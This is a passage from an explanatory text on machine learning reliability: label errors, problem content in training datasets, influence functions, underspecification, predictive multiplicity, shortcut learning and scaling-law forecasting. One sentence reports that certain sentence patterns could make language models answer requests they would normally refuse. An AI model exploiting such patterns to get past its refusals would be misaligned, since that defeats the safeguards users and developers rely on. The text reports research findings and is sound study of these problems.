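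Labels can be wrong too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged examples whose label conflicted with a model's confident prediction, and five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample where there were too many. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with the existing label. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 test images. Both figures are minimums because nobody checked the examples the algorithm didn't flag. The errors did not change the ranking of models on the two datasets tested for this. But if a modestly larger share of ImageNet's test images had been mislabelled, a smaller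 model would have beaten a larger one on the corrected labels, even though the larger one does better on the original labels. A lender whose staff sometimes recorded a late payment as a default could choose the wrong model for the same reason.

The most serious discovery was that LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images, included links to images of child sexual abuse. Developers used parts of the list to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material and used classifiers to look for more. The search found many hundreds of known images, as well as new ones that outside parties later verified. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models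 Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the images. Fortune (2023) reported that many image generators derived in some way from LAION data, but that it was not always clear which ones.

LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled the list, had filtered for such material before release. It withdrew the dataset at once and compared it with more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations. LAION (2024) reported removing 2,236 links, including 1,008 that the Stanford audit had found. It calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound covers only images that those organisations had already fingerprinted. LAION concluded that current filters are not reliable enough on their own.

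Similar problems turned up in its successor, DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images released in 2023. Its builders warned that it very probably contained sensitive data, and they ran a tool that finds faces so that the download program could blur them. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined a random 0.1% of the dataset. They estimate from this sample that the whole dataset contains at least 136,000 images of résumés, and that the tool missed at least 100 million images of real faces. They also found credit card and passport numbers. The builders had expected sensitive data but did not know how much there was. CommonPool is also a list of links, so each user has to download the images again, and pages change or disappear over time. Two developers who report training on CommonPool may therefore have used somewhat different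 images.

By 2026, some developers were running such checks before training. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes small language models for phones and similar devices, reports removing 2.3 million documents that shared a run of 13 words with a test question. Three of its sources turned out to be overlapping selections from Common Crawl, and removing duplicates cut the collection by 11.6%. A developer who combined the three without checking for duplicates would have unknowingly trained on some pages several times. These checks address problems already familiar from earlier audits, and they can miss problems that nobody has thought to look for.

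### Estimating the effect of one example

Developers who have every training document can use training data attribution to try to estimate which ones led the model to a particular answer. This usually means estimating how the model's loss on a given case would change if they removed one training example and trained again. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that measuring this directly requires one retraining per example. Training the larger Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Repeating that for each of the 3.87 billion documents in its main training mix would take about 500 million years.

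Influence functions are a shortcut from the statistics of the 1970s. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. For a training example z and a test example z′, the formula is

influence of z on z′ = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a list of slopes with one for each weight. It describes how training on z shifts the weights. H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which records how the slopes of the average training loss change as the weights move. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives the distance the weights would move once the other examples are taken into account. They move far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and only slightly where moving would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. Multiplying by ∇L(z′), the gradient for the test example, then gives the effect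 of that movement on the test loss. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights against the slope.

The result is the rate at which the test loss on z′ changes as z gets more weight in training. If this influence is positive, more weight on z would increase the loss on z′. Removing one of n training examples amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −1/n times the influence, as *CUPID* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for robots, explains.

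A simple credit model with a single weight w, which it gives every applicant as the risk score, illustrates the formula. Of 100 past borrowers, 25 defaulted, so training with the squared loss gives w = 0.25, where the curvature of the loss is 2. The slope of the loss is 2 × (0.25 − 1) = −1.5 for one of the defaulters and 2 × (0.25 − 0) = 0.5 for a new borrower who repaid. The influence of the defaulter on the new borrower's loss is −(0.5 × ½ × −1.5) = 0.375, so the formula predicts that removing the defaulter would lower that loss by 0.375/100, or 0.00375. Retraining on the other 99 borrowers gives w = 24/99, and the loss falls by 0.00373.

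The estimate is this good because the loss is shaped like a bowl and training has reached the bottom. Neural networks rarely meet either condition. *Under the Influence* notes that their loss is often flat in some directions, so H has no inverse, or curves downward in others. It also notes that developers usually stop training before it converges. H is also very large, with about 10²¹ entries for a model with 32 billion weights.

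Researchers therefore use approximations, some of which simplify H. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes others that leave H out and score a training example by how closely its gradient resembles that of the test example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that makes two altered copies of the model, one trained a little towards a given output and the other a little away from it. The training examples whose loss changes most under the two copies count as the most influential.

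Researchers can fairly test any such method by removing data and retraining the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a common version, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data and check how well the attribution scores predict those models' outputs. Attribution methods have a mixed record at best when tested against retraining. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies, published between 2020 and 2024, that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. In preliminary experiments for *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), influence scores in several subject areas tended to rank data in the opposite order from its measured usefulness. Those experiments were very small, and the paper suggests the small training sets may have distorted the curvature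 estimates, so they are weak evidence about large models.

The accuracy of these estimates is mostly unknown for the largest models, because retraining them to check is too expensive. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* notes that researchers also judge methods by how well they work in applications, such as finding the source of a fact or choosing good training data. That is reasonable evidence of usefulness, but a method could find documents that state a fact without identifying the ones that taught it to the model. Developers already use the estimates. *MobileLLM-R2* selected training examples by their estimated influence on the desired abilities, so its choice of data depends partly on a calculation that nobody can easily check.

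Measuring one document's influence on a model is hard partly because documents repeat each other. If a thousand pages state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page rightly gets an influence score near zero, even though removing all thousand might erase the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* finds that such redundancy lowers the performance of attribution methods. The Data Shapley technique addresses this by averaging an example's contribution over many different subsets of the data, but in its basic form it requires even more retraining. Random starting weights may also make two training runs differ by more than the effect of one document.

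### What complete data would leave open

A perfect attribution method would show how much each document influenced the model, but not what the model learned from it. If a news article about a bank failure scores high, the model may have learned a fact about the bank, a phrase, or a general association between banks and trouble. Much of what a language model learns, such as grammar, also comes from so many documents that no short list of sources could explain it.

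Dodge and colleagues gave 294,000 questions to a model that had trained on C4. Each question named people from two ethnic groups and asked which one fitted a good or bad description. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good descriptions and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". Although the researchers had the whole dataset, they acknowledge that they did not show that the text caused the model's answers. The model had also been trained further on other data. To test whether the text was the cause, they would have to change it, retrain the model and see whether the answers changed.

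Even then, reading the data closely might not be enough, since some traits can pass from one model to another through text that looks harmless. If developers published all their training data, as some laws and transparency indexes encourage, more people could run audits like these, but they would have the same difficulty interpreting the data.

This problem also occurs with small, clean datasets. If a bank's youngest borrowers are also the ones with short credit histories, developers cannot tell from the data alone whether the model relies on age or on length of credit history.

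## Why is it hard to say which inputs a model will rely on?

In the example of the bank with the young borrowers, let x1 be 1 for a borrower under 25 and 0 for anyone older, and let x2 be 1 for a short credit history and 0 for a long one. The label is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who didn't. Suppose that in the bank's records everyone under 25 has a short history and defaulted, while everyone older has a long history and didn't default. Then x1, x2 and the label are equal for every borrower in the records. The model predicts risk = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2.

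For an older borrower, the model correctly predicts 0 whatever the weights are. For a young borrower, it predicts w1 + w2, and the right answer is 1. So every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits the records perfectly. The pair (1, 0) uses only age, (0, 1) uses only credit history, and (0.5, 0.5) uses both equally.

The starting weights determine which pair training produces. For a young borrower, the squared loss is (1 − w1 − w2)², and its slope with respect to each weight is −2(1 − w1 − w2). Because the slopes are equal, each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights, and the difference between them never changes. From (0, 0), training ends at (0.5, 0.5). From (0.9, −0.3), the weights sum to 0.6, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step on a young borrower adds 0.08 to each. Further steps bring the total added to each weight to 0.2, and training ends at (1.1, −0.1),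 where the difference is still 1.2.

Now suppose a 22-year-old who has had a credit card for years applies, so x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The first model predicts a risk of 0.5 and the second predicts 1.1. For a 50-year-old who has just opened an account, the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts −0.1. The bank's test set comes from the same records and contains nobody like these two applicants, so both models get a perfect score on it.

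### Many models with the same test score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. Statisticians call the collection of such models a *Rashomon set*. The name goes back to a 2001 paper by Leo Breiman and refers to the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set relative to a reference model f₀ and a tolerance ε:

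R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε }

F is the family of functions the developers chose. If the reference model is wrong on 10% of the test cases and ε is 1%, the set contains every model in the family that is wrong on at most 11%.

In a simple epidemic model, parameter values that fit the same early data can give very different forecasts. The model has two unknown numbers, the daily transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine that difference but not β or D. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value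 of D. Epidemiologists deal with this by adding outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

Nobody can write down the set of equally good models for a large network, so the researchers sampled it. They trained the same network repeatedly and changed only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. In one experiment they trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images did not clearly predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

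The classifiers also disagreed more about unfamiliar images. Two of them gave different answers for about 25% of ordinary test images, but for 51% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. For a larger network that had first been trained on 300 million images, the figures were 9% and 25%.

All 50 classifiers lost more than half their accuracy on pixelated images, so testing any one of them would have revealed the loss. Underspecification explains the much smaller differences between the classifiers, but not the large loss they shared.

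D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, using different random seeds. They then had each model compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking", and measured how closely the ratings tracked the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although all of them did about equally well on the standard similarity test. A model could therefore be accurate without relying heavily on gender, and the seed helped determine how much it relied on it.

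In a related task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, fine-tuned models that shared a first stage of training tended to have similar gender correlations. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may therefore start with a reliance that neither it nor the original developer chose or measured.

Another experiment used a network that predicts kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Hospitals take most routine blood samples in the morning, so a test at another hour may mean that staff were already worried about the patient. The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Across 15 versions of the network, performance fell and varied more from one version to another. Two versions that differed only in their random seed mostly changed their decisions at different moments and for different patients. In a preliminary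 test, a version trained without the times did just as well on the ordinary test set.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Ten versions of a skin-disease classifier varied in accuracy on particular skin types, but chance could explain the variation for most types, and the researchers call those results exploratory. However, experiments that change only the random seed probably understate the problem, because developers also make many arbitrary choices about settings and data formats.

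D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call *structural* failures, in which a misleading pattern improves accuracy on the training population. For example, dermatologists often draw ink marks around lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a model that uses the ink will do better on their photographs. Every well-trained model is likely to use such a pattern, and someone who knows how the data was produced might predict this. In underspecification, the pattern is only one of several that would give equally good accuracy, so developers have to train the model and test it to find out whether it relies on that pattern.

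### How many people get a different answer?

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures how many people such choices affect. It defines *ambiguity* as the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model, and *discrepancy* as the largest share of predictions that would change if the developers switched to a single competing model.

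In one small example, 100 people fall into four groups of 25, and no linear rule can classify more than three of the groups correctly. Four rules each get three groups right, and each misclassifies a different group. Any two of these rules disagree about 50 people, a discrepancy of 50%. Every person's prediction depends on which rule the developers pick, so the ambiguity is 100%.

In their main experiments, Marx and colleagues trained models to predict whether people would be arrested again. One dataset came from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. The most accurate linear model they trained on it was wrong about 32.7% of the training records. They then searched for models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. One of these changed the most accurate model's prediction for 17% of people, and 44% of people would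 get a different prediction from at least one of them. Across eight datasets, the share of people whose prediction could change in this way ranged from 4% to 53%.

The models also used the inputs differently. In the most accurate one, a misdemeanour charge had a weight of −0.2, compared with −16.4 for being at least 46 years old, so the type of charge hardly mattered. In the competitor that changed 17% of the predictions, the two weights were −7.5 and −7.8, so the type of charge mattered about as much as age. Someone who read only one of these models would therefore reach a different conclusion about how relevant the type of charge is to rearrest, depending on which one they read.

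Ambiguity is a worst-case measure because it counts a person if even one unusual competing model changes their prediction. Accuracy also limits how much two models can disagree. They can give a person different yes-or-no predictions only if one of them is wrong about that person, so the discrepancy can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Here that limit is 32.7% + 33.7%, or 66.4%. If the best model's error rate were 2% and its competitor's were 3%, the limit would be 5%. But this limit applies only to people like those in the data. The two versions of the toy credit model made no mistakes on the bank's records and still disagreed about new kinds of applicant.

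Ambiguity may also affect some groups more than others. For predictions of violent rearrest, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites later work that found a similar pattern in models that output probabilities. Disagreement was greatest for people near the decision threshold and disproportionately affected minority groups.

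Listing every model in a Rashomon set is generally infeasible, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes, so developers need a way to estimate the disagreement with less computation. Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights, and found an ambiguity of 10% on the ProPublica data, when the true figure was 44%. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports better results from a small collection of models, which came close to the figures from a complete list of about two million decision trees. The paper attributes this to the models differing in their training data as well as their settings. That probably explains the contrast with the earlier result, though a method that works for small decision trees may not work for large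 neural networks.

Having many equally accurate models can also be useful. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* notes that a model picked at random from the set may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory one, so developers have a reason to search for a fairer model. But the search may not leave them with a single model. When Marx and colleagues broke ties by choosing the models with the smallest gap in accuracy between racial groups, 102 competing models remained. According to *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026), other researchers have found that requiring equal treatment of groups can make predictions for individuals more arbitrary.

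### What models turned out to be using

A *shortcut* is a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data but not where people use the model. In the best-known medical case, researchers found one before any patient was at risk. In the mid-1990s, an American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

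A less accurate system, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to lower their risk. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have taken away that treatment.

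The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, though it could not check this by reading them. The asthma problem was fixable, but the researchers worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody knew about, so they used logistic regression instead.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found good reason for this worry when they trained a more accurate model that people could still read, because it adds up separate curves for single variables and a few pairs of variables. It again associated asthma with lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS summary of a later talk by Caruana, says that the 1990s team missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease because the rule-based system had no rules about them. A readable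 model can therefore show that a pattern exists in the data, but it may miss other patterns, and it cannot prove that a different model uses the ones it finds.

Whether such a pattern is an error also depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the care they normally receive, and asthma does predict a better outcome under that care. But a doctor deciding what care to give needs to know how patients would fare without it.

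Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a shortcut by testing models at other hospitals. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

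The team trained another network to tell the hospitals apart. It correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two training hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But removing the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital.

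The team then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the rates at the two hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
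| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from hospitals it had trained on and, in general, the worse it did on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network was using a shortcut, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the results changed with it. They were studying a copy of a published research model, so they found the problem before clinical use. Training on X-rays from a single hospital might not have avoided it. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The team later discovered that the two departments used different brands of scanner and that one stored its images with the colours inverted.

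The same problem appeared in models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that these models lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in a dataset from a single region, but models trained on such a dataset also did badly on images from elsewhere.

Shortcuts in ordinary photographs can be just as easy to miss. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on a well-known set of 9,963 photographs, using heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that contributed most to an answer. For horses, the heatmaps for one classifier, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. The other classifier was an older type and was also accurate, but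 its heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

The researchers confirmed this by editing the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The neural network used a different shortcut, which the team found only by automatically grouping similar heatmaps. The developers had padded the edges of the photographs to make them square, and the network used the plain blue padding to recognise aeroplanes. Both classifiers were research models, but other researchers had used the photographs for years without noticing the tags.

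Some patterns are invisible even to experts who are looking for them. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do (*Reading Race*, 2021, an early version of a 2022 paper led by Judy Gichoya). For Black patients, AUC was 0.97 or more on chest X-rays from the training hospitals and at least 0.96 at other hospitals. Body mass index and diagnoses each predicted race barely better than chance. The networks still worked on X-rays filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell what the images showed. Predictions from a ninth of an image were often nearly as good as predictions from the whole. The researchers could not find any particular feature that explained the result.

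Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a model trained only to detect disease contains information about race. They froze its weights, replaced the last layer with a new one, and trained the new layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The experiment does not establish their conclusion that models are likely to use such cues in their decisions, because the new layer may pick out information that the original one ignored. To show that a diagnosis depends on race, researchers would have to change the racial information in an image without changing the signs of disease, which is hard to do when nobody knows what the racial information consists of.

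In another case, researchers found the problem only after the system was in use. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. They had unusually good access to both its risk scores and patients' records, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness, and because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on treating them. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

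Unlike in the other cases, the software here predicted what its developers had trained it to predict. The mistake was in the choice of label, which people could have questioned without examining the model's weights. They would still have needed health records to measure the effect.

### Shortcuts in language models

Shortcuts in text can be more abstract than a tag in the corner of a photograph. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between a prompt's grammatical pattern and its subject. If most geography questions in a training set have the same sentence structure, a model may associate that structure with geography and do worse when the structure and subject don't match. The researchers found this by testing models on such mismatches. They also found a previously unknown weakness, which is that certain sentence patterns could make a model answer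 requests it would normally refuse.

The researchers tested models already in public use, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, but they call those results speculative. They could not confirm whether these models had trained on FlanV2, the collection of instructions in question, so they could not attribute a drop in performance to the shortcut rather than to something else. The study also left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so it is not good evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

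*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) avoids the uncertainty about training data by planting a shortcut in the training text, making certain family names more likely to appear with certain personal attributes. The models then stated false attributes confidently, and common methods for detecting invented facts missed these errors. Training the models further to decline questions they could not answer did not work when the association was strong. The paper also proves that a simplified kind of model must rely on such associations to do well on new data.

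### What reduces the problem

In the bank's toy example, a single new record could determine which input the model relies on. Suppose the bank finds a borrower under 25 with a long credit history who repaid. A perfect fit then requires w1 = 0 and w2 = 1, and training reaches those weights from any starting point. A million more records like the old ones would make no difference. The useful data are cases in which the competing patterns predict different outcomes, and developers can collect them on purpose only if they know what those patterns are.

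More varied data has helped somewhat. In Indiana, the pneumonia network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on data from only one. But the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the improvement may be due to chance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 misleading patterns to test 15 models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning on artificial examples made the models less dependent on shortcuts, even ones the examples did not cover, but it also reduced their overall performance.

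Developers can also test a model under distribution shift, meaning on data that differs from its training data in a way that matters for its use, as in the Indiana tests. They can measure accuracy separately for different groups, or change one detail of an input and see whether the output changes. These tests reveal many problems that an ordinary test set misses. But D'Amour and colleagues found that models that did well on one such test often did no better on another, so passing a few gives limited assurance about the rest.

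Such tests also require someone to have an idea of what to test for. *UNMASK* (2026) partly automates this step for models that classify text. One language model reads batches of training examples without their labels, suggests superficial patterns that should not matter for the task, and writes a short piece of code to check whether a text contains each pattern. A second language model then edits texts so that researchers can see whether the pattern affects the classifier's answers. This could find shortcuts before a model goes into use, but only ones that a language model can put into words, so a search of this kind would probably miss the racial information in X-rays.

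Constraints on the model can exclude patterns that developers already know are wrong. Caruana fixed a problem with pneumonia patients over 100 by requiring that the predicted risk never fall as age rises. With a readable model, developers can also delete the asthma term or redraw its curve, which is one reason the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and others prefer such models for important decisions. Constraints work less well when the information developers want to exclude is spread across many inputs. A bank can remove age from its forms, but the length of a customer's credit history is still a clue to it. Removing race from an X-ray seems to require damaging the image enough to make it useless for diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model's results for each racial group and training it to equalise them.

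Some constraints make training more predictable without making the model right. If the bank adds a small penalty for large weights, the toy model ends up close to (0.5, 0.5) from any starting point, so the bank would know beforehand how the model will use age and credit history. But if only credit history affects repayment, the model will still be wrong about the 22-year-old.

How much a constraint lowers a model's test score depends on why the model used the pattern. In an underspecified problem, other models are equally accurate without the pattern, so excluding it should not lower the score on the ordinary test, as was the case when time stamps were removed from the kidney model. If the pattern really does predict the label in the training data, as asthma did, excluding it will usually lower the test score even if it makes the model safer for patients, so a team that chooses models only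 by test score will choose the more dangerous one.

Averaging many equally accurate models does not reliably solve the problem either, because some of them may do badly on new kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues suggest choosing a model that passes tests relevant to its use. But the test results apply only to that model's trained weights, not to the training procedure that produced them. If the bank retrains its model next year with the same code and a different random seed, it will have to run the tests again.

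## Can a model's abilities be forecast before it is trained?

A bank can train its credit model twenty times with different random seeds and keep a version that passes its tests, but the developers of a large language model can rarely afford to do that. They also have to commit the money before there is anything to test. At that stage they can accurately forecast the model's average error at predicting text, but forecasting what the model will be able to do has proved much harder.

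### A formula for the average error

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it assigned probability p to the token that actually follows, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. Developers average this loss over text they kept out of training. They often report the result as *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, the same uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

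The loss falls smoothly as models, datasets and computation grow. According to *Scaling Laws*, an online guide to the subject, this is why leading teams can fit a curve to small models and stake a year of computing on where it leads. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one of the best-known versions in 2022, using more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from the runs as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because α is so small, ten times as many weights cut the second term by only about 54%, and they leave the third unchanged.

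The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives 1.94 for a model with a quarter of the weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes roughly as much computation. DeepMind trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. The formula's constants are less certain than they look. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data recovered from the paper's graphs. Their version gives Chinchilla nearly the same loss, 1.97, but puts the floor at 1.82, so the two versions' predictions differ more for much larger models.

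OpenAI described a stricter check in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Its researchers used a simpler formula, L = aCᵇ + c, where C is the computation spent on training, and fitted it to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results. The finished model's loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had not trained on, was very close to the forecast. OpenAI did not publish the constants or the amount of computation, so outsiders cannot redo the fit. Such a forecast also depends on the large run using the same methods as the small ones.

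### From average error to particular tasks

The loss is an average over every kind of text, so one ability may hardly affect it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.99. The loss on those tokens falls by about 2.3, but the average falls by 0.00023. No one would notice this on a loss curve, although the model has gone from usually failing at sums to almost always getting them right.

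Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.30 will choose it if the others get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. If a larger model gives the right option 0.35 but a wrong one 0.40, its loss on the right answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that total error followed a scaling law, but particular skills could appear without warning. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion weights was correct 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was correct 80% of the time.

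The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues called such skills *emergent abilities*, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their account as saying that a model performs at random until it reaches a certain scale and then does much better than chance. Their examples included multi-step reasoning. If they were right, a developer who extrapolated from small models' results would predict that larger models would fail too.

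### Does the scoring rule create the jump?

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has 10 tokens and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model has the same chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is the chance for one token raised to the tenth power.

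| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting all 10 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

From the second row to the last, the loss falls by less than 0.1 while the share of correct answers rises from 35% to 90%. If the model had a 0.5 chance of getting each token right, it would get one answer in a thousand right, and a test of 100 questions would probably record zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a score that rises by the same amount each time the model doubles in size will still appear to jump if researchers report only whether it has passed a fixed threshold.

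Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the curves became much smoother. When they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model gave the right option the highest probability.

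This argument convincingly explains why all-or-nothing scores jump, and it means that such a jump is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The jump still matters to users, because a bank transfer with nine of its ten account digits right still goes to the wrong account. To forecast an ability, developers also still have to know which task to measure and find a smoother measure that can already detect some ability in small models.

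Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same data and tested them repeatedly during training. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and maths problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

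The pattern on the exam questions remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right option instead of counting right answers. The multiple-choice format is an unlikely cause, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. They suspect that the exam questions were harder. The Brier score, another continuous measure, did improve before the threshold, but they argue that it can improve without the model getting better at the task. These results suggest that the scoring rule doesn't fully explain the pattern, though a more sensitive measure might still have shown earlier progress.

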